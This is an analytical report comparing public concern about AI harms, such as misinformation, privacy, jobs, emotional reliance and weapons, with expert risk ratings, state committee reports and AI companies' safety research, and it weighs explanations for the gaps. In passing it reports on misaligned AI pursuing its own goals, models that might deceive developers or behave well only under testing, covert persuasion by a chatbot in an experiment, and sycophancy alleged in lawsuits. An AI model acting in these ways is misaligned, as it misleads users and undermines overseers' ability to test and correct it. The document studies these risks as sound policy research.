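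The experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments add no new protections against AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they take realistic, cost-effective measures. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual.

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
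|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

"Competitive dynamics" means a race in which developers or states release unsafe systems to get ahead. "Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception or weapons design, whether a criminal uses them or the AI system causes harm by itself. This category overlaps with weapons and cyberattacks, so the experts partly rated the same danger twice. The order within the top five means little because only 0.05 points separate first place from fifth.

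With pragmatic mitigations, the experts still put the chance of catastrophe above 10% for five risks. Three are in the table, and the other two are environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%). The estimate for misaligned AI, which pursues its own goals against people's wishes, fell from about 17% to 9%. The experts may think safeguards work better against misaligned AI than against unemployment, but Saeri and colleagues note that risks with high starting estimates also had more room to fall.

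The panel also rated who should deal with each risk. It gave developers of general-purpose AI 4 or 5 out of 5 for responsibility on nearly all 24 risks, and it rated governments and regulators about as high. The experts therefore hold both responsible for everyday harms too.

### Panel selection and the meaning of "catastrophic"

To qualify, experts needed two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to AI risk research. Saeri and colleagues recruited them through a database of specialists, referrals, professional networks and a public self-nomination form. Of the 826 people invited from the database or through referrals, 163 took part. People who consider AI dangerous are probably more likely to accept such an invitation. The panel in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* included members from the British and Korean AI safety institutes and from large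 companies. Only nine of the 272 experts worked at a frontier AI company, so the ratings are largely independent of the companies whose work they are used to judge.

Experts rated severity only for risks they said they knew about, so 34 people rated environmental harm, 66 rated inequality and unemployment, and 125 rated misaligned AI. With groups of this size, the difference between 11% for unemployment and 9% for misaligned AI is too small to be meaningful. Specialists may also take their own subject unusually seriously. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that domain experts tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than people with a record of accurate forecasting do. They say the panel's estimates are within a factor of ten of those on forecasting platforms, but a panel estimate of 10% could then correspond to a platform estimate of 1%.

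The broad definition of catastrophe includes more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, a lasting authoritarian takeover and a total surveillance state. If two million people, little more than 1% of American workers, each lost $50,000 in pay, the total would reach the $100 billion threshold for an expert who counts lost pay. The 11% for unemployment and the 12% for weapons may therefore refer to events of very different seriousness.

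The scale also has a gap between "severe" financial losses, which end at $10 billion, and "catastrophic" ones, which begin at $100 billion. One expert expected that losses from AI discrimination would be hard to keep below $20 billion a year. At that rate, losses would fall in the gap after one year and reach the "catastrophic" level after five.

The choice of scale affects how emotional reliance ranks. Experts rated severity across ten areas of harm, including deaths, money, privacy and democratic norms, but not loneliness, mental health or lost skills. Overreliance ranked 20th of the 24 risks by severity, but eighth when all the experts could pick the three risks that concerned them most without using the scale. They may have been thinking of harms that the scale leaves out.

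Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. The risks aren't independent, so the chance of at least one catastrophe isn't necessarily the 85% that 18 independent risks of 10% each would produce. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) warns against combining the risks. In a comment on Slattery's (2026) forum post about the study, *Prioritizing Risks from AI*, Vasco Grilo asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered every cause and not only AI. If they would barely change, he suggested, people may just be associating AI with dangers that already existed. That worry is fair for inequality and cyberattacks, which do great damage without AI, but less so for misaligned AI.

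### Risks named by state committees

Reports by state governments also indicate priorities outside the companies. By the time Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) did their study, *Regulating AI*, 31 US states had set up committees on AI, and 18 of these had published reports. They recorded which of the 24 risks in the MIT risk taxonomy each report mentioned, and compared the results with the research literature behind the taxonomy.

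| Risk | State reports that mention it | Research sources that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination | 61% | 63% |
| Lost privacy | 44% | 59% |
| False information | 44% | 37% |
| Fraud and scams | 44% | 40% |
| Inequality and worse employment | 44% | 41% |
| Overreliance | 27% | 32% |
| Concentrated power | 16% | 41% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 16% | 57% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 0% | 48% |

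States mention most everyday harms about as often as researchers do, but they rarely mention extreme risks. Four of the public's main worries each appear in 44% of the states' reports. There are only 18 of these reports, so a single report changes a percentage by more than five points, and small differences don't matter. But the gaps between states and researchers on weapons and misaligned AI are too large to dismiss for that reason.

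The reports are an imperfect measure of what the public wants. Of the 35 outside participants who informed New Jersey's committee, 19 came from industry, 11 from universities and three from civic groups. Migineishvili and colleagues also counted every mention of a risk, however brief. They found that the reports discuss AI's benefits in more depth than its risks, and 11 of the 18 committees stated economic growth as an aim.

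States also run schools and benefit programmes, while the federal government handles most national security. More state reports mention overreliance (27%) than dangerous capabilities (11%), and federal documents seem to show the reverse. According to *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026), 123 federal documents mention dangerous capabilities and 82 mention overreliance, though fewer than a third of the mentions of either topic amount to good coverage. The absence of misaligned AI from the state reports is therefore weak evidence that voters don't care about it, especially as large majorities tell pollsters they want advanced AI kept under human control.

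### Nine harms side by side

The next table combines the experts' ratings with the polls, paper counts and company documents from the sections above. Pew and YouGov count different answers as concern, so their figures aren't directly comparable. The expert column gives the estimated chance of catastrophe with pragmatic mitigations. Page counts refer to Anthropic's September 2026 system card, and the framework column covers Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. "Missing" means the sources have no separate figure for that harm, though there may still be work on it.

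| Harm | Public concern | Expert rating | Company papers | System-card tests | Framework coverage | Usage studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False information | Pew, 66% | 5–10% | 24 on accuracy, 8 on misinformation | 1 page on factual errors | None | 29% of Claude users interviewed had seen unreliable answers |
| Lost privacy | Pew, 70% | 5–10% | Missing | No heading | None | Missing |
| Fraud and impersonation | Pew, 78% | 5–10% | Missing | OpenAI tests agents for fraud | Meta only | Selected cases |
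| Job losses | Pew, 56% | 11% | Missing | No heading | None | Regular studies by Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Emotional reliance and deskilling | Pew, 57% (less human connection) | 5–10% | None found in a narrow search | OpenAI tests emotional reliance | None | One trial, plus surveys and chat analyses |
| Bias | Pew, 55% | 5–10% | Missing | 5 pages | None | An OpenAI paper on fairness |
| Concentrated power | Fifth of 16 in the Clearer Thinking study | 11% | Missing | Missing | None | Missing |
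| CBRN weapons and cyberattacks | YouGov, 44% (weapons) | 12% | Up to 11 of 80 | 30 pages | All four on weapons, three on cyberattacks | Reports on cyberattacks |
| Loss of control | YouGov, 18% (end of the human race) | 9% | 4 of 80 | 52 pages | All four | Missing |

#### Job losses

Job losses have the most uneven coverage in the table. The expert findings on them are compatible, although they seem to conflict. In Pew's survey, only a quarter of AI experts were very concerned about job loss. The Delphi panel gave a broader category, inequality and unemployment, an 11% chance of causing a catastrophe, which an expert could still consider unlikely.

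#### False information

The public and the experts agree most clearly about false information, which ranks high in most polls and came fifth for severity in the Delphi study. The Delphi panel gave misaligned AI a higher chance of catastrophe but did not place it in the top five for severity. The panel seems to expect false information to do serious damage fairly reliably, and misaligned AI to be either harmless or disastrous.

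Much of the companies' work on accuracy makes chatbots less likely to give wrong answers but does little to stop people from using AI to deceive others. Experts worry about deception too, and 22% of the panel put disinformation and influence among their top three concerns.

#### Bias

Company attention to bias has fallen, as Reuel and colleagues found, and so has attention outside the companies. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) limited the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment with advisers from over 30 countries, to risks "at the frontier of AI capabilities". They left bias and privacy, which the 2025 edition had covered, to other bodies, such as a new United Nations panel.

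*Unmitigated* (2026), a study of the world's largest companies, found that 85% of the general-purpose AI developers in its sample publicly acknowledged discrimination as a risk. A company can acknowledge a risk in one sentence of a public document, so this figure can be high even while testing declines.

The decline brings companies' priorities closer to those in the polls, where bias usually ranks low, but further from those of the state committees, which mention bias more than any other risk. Whether companies seem to neglect the public's priorities therefore depends on which measure one uses.

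#### Weapons and cyberattacks

Companies and experts agree most closely about weapons and cyberattacks. In the Delphi panel, 27% chose this risk as a top concern, more than chose any other. Companies test for it, set thresholds for it and report on real cases. Bengio and colleagues say that companies' security analyses show criminals and state-linked groups using AI to help with cyberattacks.

How the public ranks a danger depends on what the poll calls it, since weapons ranked low in YouGov's survey but hacking came first in the AI Policy Institute's first poll. A voter afraid of hacking may be thinking of her bank account, while a company's test may concern an attack on a power grid. The same defences could help with both, so company work and public concern may overlap more than the term "catastrophic risk" suggests.

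#### Loss of control

Much of Anthropic's card is about loss of control, but only four of the 80 company papers that Delaney and colleagues counted study it directly. The total rises to 54 if it includes papers on human feedback and interpretability, because their methods could help people control AI. Whether loss of control is a small part of the companies' published research or most of it therefore depends on which papers count.

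Most large companies don't discuss this risk. In *Unmitigated*, only 15% of general-purpose AI developers acknowledged misalignment. The study starts from the world's largest companies, so these developers are probably mostly established technology firms, which would explain the contrast with Anthropic's card. Only a few specialist AI companies seem to discuss loss of control at length.

#### Concentrated power

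The table has the least information on concentrated power, even though the Delphi panel ranked it fourth for severity. No framework covers it, the paper counts didn't include it, and almost none of the companies in *Unmitigated* acknowledged it. One expert on the panel pointed out that the firms developing AI are often best placed to gain from it. A company that studies concentrated power has to question its own position, which it doesn't have to do when it studies whether its model helps scammers.

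### Are job losses and mass persuasion happening?

Independent researchers have recently produced evidence on whether two of the feared harms, job losses and mass persuasion, are occurring.

In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026) reported that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. Both results fit a tentative finding by Anthropic's economists that employers first react to AI by hiring fewer beginners.

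However, Statistics Canada found no broad sign that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026), and hiring of young people in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. That suggests other causes, such as a weak economy, which could also explain part of the American and French results.

These studies partly support the public's fears. Researchers have so far found signs of harm to one age group, but no general loss of work. Concern about AI has also grown most in that group. Larger losses could still come later, because a company that stops hiring beginners can take years to shrink.

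On persuasion, researchers have shown that AI can change minds, but not that anyone has used it to do so on a large scale. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. AI therefore affected what people did as well as what they said in questionnaires.

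Hidden persuasion seems to be much weaker than open persuasion. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla gave 3,160 people a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Opinion moved by the equivalent of one percentage point after eight weeks, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

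There is therefore less evidence for the fear that a chatbot will quietly change its users' politics than for the fear of open AI campaigning. But the experiment covered only one policy, and people may hold firmer views on some subjects than others. A one-point shift could also decide a close election if a company or government caused it among millions of users. These results give companies a reason to test for open persuasion, which OpenAI no longer tracks in its Preparedness Framework.

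On fraud, Bengio and colleagues describe the use of AI in scams as well documented, but say that systematic data on how common and severe it is are limited.

### Why one correlation would mislead

A single correlation between public worry and company effort would be a simple but incomplete summary of the comparison. A value near +1 would mean that companies do most about the harms people fear most, and a value near −1 that they do least about those harms.

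A correlation between public concern and company attention would be unreliable because its sign can depend on which survey question is used. In YouGov's survey, 54% of respondents were very concerned about privacy, 45% about jobs, 44% about weapons and 37% about bias. Anthropic's card has no pages with a heading on privacy or jobs, 16 on chemical and biological weapons, five on bias and 52 on alignment, the closest match to loss of control. Across these five harms, the correlation is −0.90 if worry about loss of control is measured by the share very concerned about the end of the human race (18%), and +0.55 if it is measured by the share very concerned about a decline in human oversight (57%). Both questions come from the same survey, and either is a defensible choice.

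Even with all nine harms, a correlation would have to reach about 0.67 in either direction to pass the usual test for statistical significance. The table is also missing nine values, five of them in the column for company papers. Most are for harms that safety researchers didn't look for. Leaving those harms out would make the companies look better if they do little about them, or worse if they do a lot about them under another name.

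The comparison also depends on how the harms are grouped. Splitting weapons from cyberattacks would add a harm that companies cover well, and splitting emotional reliance from deskilling would add one they cover poorly.

#### Counting economic research as safety work

How much safety work the companies do on jobs depends heavily on how safety work is defined. If it includes only safety papers, system cards and frameworks, the companies do almost nothing about jobs, one of the public's main worries. But Anthropic and OpenAI published at least eight papers and reports on jobs in 2026 alone. By comparison, Strauss and colleagues credited five companies with eight papers on misinformation over more than five years. The two counts aren't directly comparable, because Strauss and colleagues adjusted for shared authorship, but including the work on jobs would clearly move jobs from one of the least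 studied harms to one of the most studied.

The broader definition has precedents. In a report on AI safety, Bengio and colleagues give the labour market its own five-page section, compared with eight pages for loss of control. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits OpenAI for its regular reports on malicious use, another kind of work that counts of safety papers leave out.

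A fair comparison must apply the broader definition to every harm. Companies also employ security engineers who protect users' data and product teams who reduce factual errors, and much of that work never appears in a paper. Counting economists but not engineers would make jobs look better covered than privacy simply because economists publish more.

Including economic research changes the finding from "companies ignore job losses" to "companies study job losses but don't make releases depend on them", because the system card and framework cells for jobs are still empty. Of the public's main worries, privacy would then have the least visible company work, but two of its six cells are missing, so it isn't yet clear how much of that gap is real.

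## Explanations for the mismatch

Researchers have suggested several reasons why AI companies publish so much about alignment and so little about privacy or concentrated power, but nobody has tested those reasons properly. Chalkidis and Søgaard propose five causes and admit that their list rests heavily on their own perception. The explanations are also hard to tell apart from the outside. A company might skip a test because it is hard to build, because no law requires it or because the result might be embarrassing, and the gap would look the same in each case. The best evidence comes from harms where the explanations lead to different predictions, and from two episodes at OpenAI.

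### Severity and irreversibility

The companies say they put the worst and least reversible harms first, and their safety frameworks select risks on that basis. This explanation fits biological weapons well, since experts also rate weapons among the most severe risks.

Severity does not explain the mismatch well for concentrated power. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues thought concentrated power was about as likely as misaligned AI to cause a catastrophe, even with realistic protections. A lasting authoritarian takeover would also be very hard to reverse. Yet all four companies' frameworks cover some form of AI that escapes human control, and none covers concentrated power. A company could reply that it cannot test a model for concentrated power before release. That is a reasonable defence, but it is based on how easy the harm is to measure, not how severe it is.

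### The founders' beliefs

Strauss and colleagues think the priorities come from history as well as commerce. They argue that alignment research and model testing grew out of philosophy about existential risk, which treats the model itself as the source of danger because it might act on its own. Someone who believes this will naturally study models in a laboratory. In *Building the Epistemic Community of AI Safety* (2023), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues describe how people influenced by effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, built the field through online forums, forecasting, research and prize competitions. Delaney and colleagues add that the founders of Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI had large-scale AI risks in mind when they started the companies.

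If this explanation is right, companies with these origins should do more than others about loss of control and less about everyday harms. The first prediction holds up well. Alignment is the largest subject in Anthropic's system card, while most of the general-purpose AI developers in *Unmitigated* did not acknowledge misalignment as a risk.

The evidence on the second prediction is mixed. When Reuel and colleagues scored reporting on social impacts, Anthropic had the lowest average of the four companies. But Anthropic also publishes a lot about jobs, and Dario Amodei's warnings about unemployment follow from the same belief that AI will soon be extremely capable. The founders' beliefs therefore better explain why companies study loss of control than what companies leave out.

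Strauss and colleagues also describe existential risk as low-probability events with infinite stakes, and compare concern about it to Pascal's Wager. That is unfair to many people who have this concern. The experts in Saeri and colleagues' study put the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI at about 17% within five years if nobody adds protections. Anyone who accepts a figure like that doesn't need infinite stakes to take the risk seriously.

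### Three commercial incentives

Delaney and colleagues considered what a company could gain from each kind of safety research. The company might improve its reputation with customers and potential employees, comply with regulation more easily, or make its product more useful. They judged these incentives themselves rather than asking the companies, and deliberately left out the values of leaders and staff.

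Commercial usefulness explains much of what AI companies publish research on. Training on human feedback began as a safety technique, but it also made chatbots much more helpful, and it is the largest category in the count of papers. Research on robustness lets companies sell AI for uses where mistakes have serious consequences. Research that makes AI agents less likely to seek power could also make them worse at pursuing long-term goals for a customer, and only three papers covered it.

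Interpretability, the second-largest category, is harder to explain this way because customers barely notice it and it benefits products only indirectly. Delaney and colleagues suggest that it helps companies recruit technical staff, or that it reflects the values and history of Anthropic, which wrote most of the papers.

The same three incentives also apply to the public's worries. The ratings in this table are rough estimates.

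| Harm | Reputation | Regulation | Usefulness | What the companies do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | Strong | Weak | Strong | More papers than on any other high-risk area counted |
| Leaked personal data | Strong | Strong in Europe | Weak | Some papers, no heading in Anthropic's card |
| Fraud | Moderate | Moderate | Weak | Ban scammers, run some tests |
| Bias | Moderate | Strong | Weak | Report in less detail than they used to |
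| Emotional reliance | Weak before the lawsuits | Growing | Possibly negative | OpenAI has tested for it since 2025 |
| Job loss | Possibly negative | Weak | Negative | Publish economic research |

Of the public's fears, wrong answers best fit a commercial explanation. A chatbot that makes fewer mistakes is a better product, so companies work on accuracy even with little legal pressure. Delaney and colleagues mention that a 2023 draft of China's AI rules required AI-generated content to be "true and accurate", and that the final version dropped this requirement, probably because no system could comply.

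Legal and reputational pressure doesn't explain companies' reporting on bias as well. Discrimination law and the fear of scandal should have kept companies reporting on it, but the reports became less detailed, and one company employee blamed the political climate. Reputational pressure depends on whom a company wants to please, which can change much faster than the law.

Commercial incentives may work against safety on emotional reliance, because a chatbot that encourages people to log off could lose business. Chalkidis and Søgaard see no economic reason for companies to encourage users to disengage and think regulation is necessary.

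The incentive analysis fails most clearly on job loss. AI companies regularly publish research on the subject, even though they sell products that do people's work and would seem to have good reason to avoid it. One possible reason is that research on jobs also advertises what AI can do. Another is that governments will debate job loss anyway, and a company with its own data has more influence on that debate.

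### Legal liability

A company that documents a fault in its own product creates evidence for a future lawsuit. Delaney and colleagues raise this problem for companies that build deceptive models to study them. If something later goes wrong, a court may be more likely to find the company negligent because it knew about the danger. Strauss and colleagues apply the same reasoning to records of how people use AI, which could reveal bias, privacy leaks or manipulation. They call the companies' secrecy "economically rational" and propose legal protection for companies that share these records with researchers.

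Recent lawsuits suggest that this fear is realistic. In October 2026, eight US states sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the complaints cite warnings from whistleblowers and other insiders as evidence that the company should have known about the dangers. The complaints also cite OpenAI's admissions about an incident involving its AI agents and the software platform Hugging Face.

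Fear of lawsuits is a poor explanation for missing tests, because keeping quiet doesn't remove the legal risk. The states' main charge is that OpenAI called its products safe without good grounds, and a company facing that charge would want test results to show. Liability also gives companies reasons to hide alignment failures, yet both Anthropic and OpenAI publish them. Anthropic even reported its model's weak results in long test conversations about self-harm. Fear of lawsuits better explains the lack of data on actual victims, such as how many people lost money to AI-aided scams.

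### Ease of measurement

Chalkidis and Søgaard propose that the mismatch arises partly because some harms are easier to study than others. Researchers can recognise violent or abusive text in a single reply and already have plenty of data for training filters, whereas dependence on a chatbot may become visible only over many conversations. Chalkidis and Søgaard add that academics need to publish often and companies want early successes to build trust, so both prefer problems on which they expect quick progress.

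The difficulty of measuring a harm explains fairly well why companies dealt with hate speech years before emotional reliance, but it doesn't explain their interest in loss of control. Finding out whether a model would deceive its developers is extremely difficult, partly because the model might behave well during the test. Companies will apparently work on a harm that is hard to measure if they think it matters enough. Difficulty probably affects which everyday harms they work on more than whether they work on everyday or catastrophic ones.

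### Regulation

Companies have to obey the law, so Chalkidis and Søgaard expect them to prioritize harms that regulations already cover. OpenAI's treatment of manipulation is good evidence for this. It dropped persuasion from its own safety framework in April 2025, then took up manipulation again a year later in the framework it wrote for regulators.

For catastrophic risks as a whole, the influence ran in both directions, since lawmakers borrowed from the companies' frameworks. Privacy is also a problem for this explanation, because Europe has strict privacy law, yet most of the model releases that Reuel and colleagues studied came with no information on privacy. Perhaps company lawyers and engineers do the work the law requires without publishing tests of the model.

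### Industry influence on universities

Finally, Chalkidis and Søgaard argue that universities now follow the industry's research agenda because AI companies have so much money, computing power and talent. This would explain why researchers outside the companies haven't filled the gaps.

The evidence for this is limited. Universities still publish far more than companies do on bias and misinformation. Strauss and colleagues also found surprisingly little joint authorship between the two, though researchers often move from one to the other. The argument is more convincing for deskilling and addiction, because the leading technical conferences published almost nothing on either. But academics may also have avoided those subjects because studies of users are slow and expensive.

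### Effects on society and unpublished work

Job loss isn't a defect in a model, since a chatbot that does an accountant's work perfectly may put more accountants out of work than one that makes mistakes. It therefore makes sense for economists rather than safety teams to study the problem, which is how Anthropic and OpenAI divide the work.

Concentrated power is also an effect on society, so if this explanation is right, the companies' economists or policy staff should be studying it. OpenAI's *The “How” and “Why”* lists the distribution of economic power among the subjects its economists study, but the one paper it gives as an example from that area is about how AI agents affect work. The companies' conflict of interest may be part of the reason.

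Some relevant work may be unpublished, especially on defences against attack. Strauss and colleagues found signs that companies and universities published fewer AI papers in 2024 than in 2023. The fall was especially steep at Google DeepMind, which may be holding back results for competitive reasons. They also found that Google DeepMind publishes on privacy and security, which they linked to Google's interest in selling secure cloud services. At least some of the apparent gap on privacy therefore comes from where people have looked.

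The weakness of this explanation is that it fits almost any gap. A company that publishes nothing about fraud could have a large secret team working on it or no team at all. Companies could show which is true, without revealing any methods, by publishing how many people work on each harm.

### Emotional reliance before and after the lawsuits

OpenAI began testing for emotional reliance after a period of public pressure, which is some evidence that the pressure caused the change.

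| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Megan Garcia sues over the death of her son Sewell Setzer, 14, who had used Character.AI |
| March 2025 | OpenAI and MIT publish research on emotional use of ChatGPT |
| August 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-5 and says it is working on better tests related to distress |
| August 26, 2025 | The family of Adam Raine, 16, sues OpenAI |
| October 3, 2025 | OpenAI updates ChatGPT's default model |
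| October 27, 2025 | OpenAI adds emotional reliance to its standard safety tests |
| November 6, 2025 | Seven more lawsuits against OpenAI |
| January 2026 | Google and Character.AI agree to settle the Garcia case |
| June 2026 | Florida sues OpenAI |
| October 14, 2026 | Eight more states sue OpenAI |

The first case concerned a rival of OpenAI, and JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) calls its settlement a landmark for AI-related harm. OpenAI first faced legal trouble over a user's death when Raine's family alleged that ChatGPT had advised him on how to kill himself. The lawyers claimed that OpenAI had rushed its chatbot to market to make money (Arshad, *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*, 2025).

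OpenAI responded to cases of this kind in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published on the day of the Raine lawsuit. The company said it had planned to speak after its next major update, but that "recent heartbreaking cases" had made it do so sooner. It also admitted that its safeguards can weaken during long conversations. The post doesn't mention the lawsuit, but it is direct evidence that public tragedies affected when OpenAI disclosed what it knew.

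Public pressure can't be the whole explanation, because some of the work had already started. OpenAI said in its August post that it was working on emotional reliance and that GPT-5 had improved in this area. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) adds that the company had already promised, in the original system card, better benchmarks for mental and emotional distress. Most likely, the deaths and lawsuits sped up work that OpenAI had begun and made the company more willing to talk about it. If so, the earlier gap existed partly because OpenAI hadn't published work it was already doing.

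The episode also suggests that companies don't always hide evidence of harm when they fear a lawsuit. Two months after the Raine family sued, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of weekly users, or roughly 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. A company concerned only with avoiding liability would hardly have volunteered this. But OpenAI published the estimate alongside claims that such conversations are extremely rare and that its model had become much safer, which could help its defence.

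More lawsuits followed. The November cases involved six adults and one teenager, and four of the seven had died by suicide. The plaintiffs say OpenAI released GPT-4o early despite internal warnings that it was too sycophantic (Associated Press, 2025, *OpenAI faces 7 lawsuits claiming ChatGPT drove people to suicide, delusions*). In the 2026 cases, the states argue that sycophancy and imitation of human emotion show that OpenAI was trying to make users dependent. The courts have yet to decide whether these allegations are true.

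Other companies reacted differently. Strauss and colleagues point out that Meta began allowing explicit romantic roleplay with its chatbots after the first lawsuits against Character.AI. Anthropic's September 2026 system card still has no heading on emotional reliance. Perhaps a company responds only when it is sued itself, though OpenAI had more reason than most to study the problem anyway, because ChatGPT has so many ordinary users.

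The state lawsuits also mention harm to critical thinking, which gives us a new way to check whether legal pressure makes companies measure a harm. If it does, tests for deskilling should start to appear in OpenAI's system cards over the next year or two.

### The dispute over OpenAI's economic research

The second episode concerns findings that a company might not want to publish. The economist Tom Cunningham left OpenAI's economic research team in September 2025. He wrote in a farewell message that the team was under pressure to act as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), which summarises a WIRED report from that December. WIRED's sources said that at least one other member had also left. Some sources said that OpenAI had become more cautious about publishing work on economic harms such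 as job displacement, and preferred to publish good news.

OpenAI denied suppressing research. Its spokesman, Rob Friedlander, said the company had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron "Ronnie" Chatterji, in 2024. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that OpenAI should talk about hard subjects but also had to take responsibility for outcomes because it puts AI into the world.

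Neither reply really answers the complaint. A team can grow and still publish selectively. Kwon's message suggests that OpenAI expects its researchers to do more than describe problems, and an economist could reasonably see that as pressure. But the accusations come mostly from unnamed people, and eWeek doesn't identify a specific finding that OpenAI blocked.

Disagreements over publishing at OpenAI go back further. Until late 2024, the economists belonged to Miles Brundage's group, which prepared for highly advanced AI. When he resigned, the company broke up the group and moved the economists under Chatterji, ITPro's *Another senior staffer just left OpenAI* reported. Brundage wrote that the limits on what he could publish had "become too much", according to Obsolete's *End of an Era*. He also said some limits are reasonable in industry and that he had helped write OpenAI's. His complaint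 was about his own work, so it is only indirect evidence about the economists.

OpenAI's later publications are some evidence that it isn't hiding all bad news about jobs. Its April 2026 study covered 921 occupations with about 148 million US jobs, and OpenAI put 18% of those jobs, or nearly 27 million, at higher risk. But Kollmeyer described the study as a counter to gloomier forecasts, and reported its conclusion that even these jobs were more likely to be reorganised or to grow in number than to disappear. The summary of *Work at the Frontier*, OpenAI's November study with the freelancing platform Upwork, mentions both shifting demand and larger budgets for AI-related projects.

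These publications could come from an honest team that found the outlook to be mixed, or from a team under pressure that presented bad news in a reassuring way. To tell the difference, readers would need to know which studies OpenAI started and then dropped.

Outside research could help. OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026) announced a public release of data on how people in nearly 100 countries use ChatGPT for 165 kinds of work activity. In June, OpenAI also began a programme that lets selected economists use its tools and datasets (OpenAI, 2026). But OpenAI picks the projects partly for how well they fit its own priorities, and they go through unspecified "review processes". OpenAI doesn't say in the announcement whether it can stop an economist from publishing an unwelcome result.

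Anthropic's head of economics has publicly taken a much calmer view of job losses than its chief executive (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*). That is mild evidence that Anthropic's economists can disagree with their boss. But a company that sells AI to employers also benefits from reporting that AI hasn't hurt the job market so far. Gloomy forecasts aren't necessarily more honest. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to influence regulation. Commercial interest could push a company towards either optimism or alarm, so the tone of its research is poor evidence of how independent its researchers are.

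### Why the public worries about other harms

The public's priorities also need explaining. In the late 1970s, the psychologists Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein asked several groups of Americans to rate the risk of 30 activities and technologies. College students and members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, ranked nuclear power as the most dangerous. Fifteen professional risk assessors ranked it 20th, below X-rays and swimming.

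Both lay groups gave nuclear power the lowest death toll of the 30 in an average year, but they thought a disastrous year could be terrible. So they hadn't simply overestimated how many people it kills. The experts' ratings closely followed average yearly deaths. Slovic later wrote that dread and unfamiliarity affect how risky a technology seems to the public. Dread is strongest when a danger is catastrophic, involuntary, unfairly shared or beyond people's control, and unfamiliarity is strongest when a danger is new, invisible or poorly understood.

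Human extinction caused by AI should score very high on both dread and unfamiliarity, so Slovic's work would lead us to expect the public to be more alarmed about it than specialists are, as with nuclear power. The pattern is almost the reverse, with AI companies stressing catastrophe and the public giving higher ratings to impersonation, false information and lost privacy.

The mismatch probably exists partly because many people don't find extinction believable. In The Argument's poll, only 27% of voters thought it likely. Nuclear accidents were easier to imagine because people knew what an atomic bomb could do. Dread may also contribute to the everyday worries, since people can't choose whether a criminal clones their voice, and workers may lose their jobs while their employers keep the savings.

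People may fear AI partly because they are unfamiliar with it. Anthropic's poll of Americans gives this explanation some support, since people who never used AI worried more about job loss than those who used it at work every day. But people who dislike AI may avoid it, so the poll doesn't prove that using AI makes anyone less worried.

Personal experience explains worry about wrong answers much better than worry about jobs. The Claude users Anthropic interviewed had mostly seen unreliable answers themselves, but they mostly expected job displacement rather than having experienced it. Fear of job loss must have other sources, such as news reports, company executives' predictions or memories of earlier automation.

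Media coverage is a plausible source of such fears. In a 1979 study of two American newspapers, Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic found that both gave homicides and accidents far more space than diseases that killed many more people, and that readers' mistakes about causes of death followed a similar pattern. The study couldn't prove that newspapers caused the mistakes, since editors may print what readers already find frightening.

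For AI, the chatbot lawsuits are a small piece of evidence against a simple media explanation. National outlets covered the Raine case in August 2025, yet bonds with AI companions ranked second to last among 16 concerns in Clearer Thinking's study that October. The study can't settle the question because it had only 403 participants and its question was about companionship, not suicide. Pollsters could test the explanation better by asking the same question every month and comparing the answers with the number of news stories.

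### Which explanations fit which harms

No explanation covers every harm, but some fit particular harms much better than others. The table lists the best candidate for each harm and the evidence that could disprove it.

| Harm | Best explanation | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| False information | Accuracy makes products more useful | Whether companies spend as much on stopping deliberate deception, which does less for sales |
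| Lost privacy | Companies do the work elsewhere or don't publish it | Staff numbers and independent audits |
| Fraud | Companies ban scammers instead of testing models, and keep their methods secret | Spending on investigations, and figures on victims' losses |
| Job losses | It is an effect on society, so economists study it | A list of unpublished and abandoned studies |
| Emotional reliance | It was hard to measure until deaths and lawsuits made it urgent | Whether companies that nobody has sued adopt similar tests |
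| Concentrated power | It is hard to test for, and the companies have a conflict of interest | Whether companies fund outside research they can't veto |
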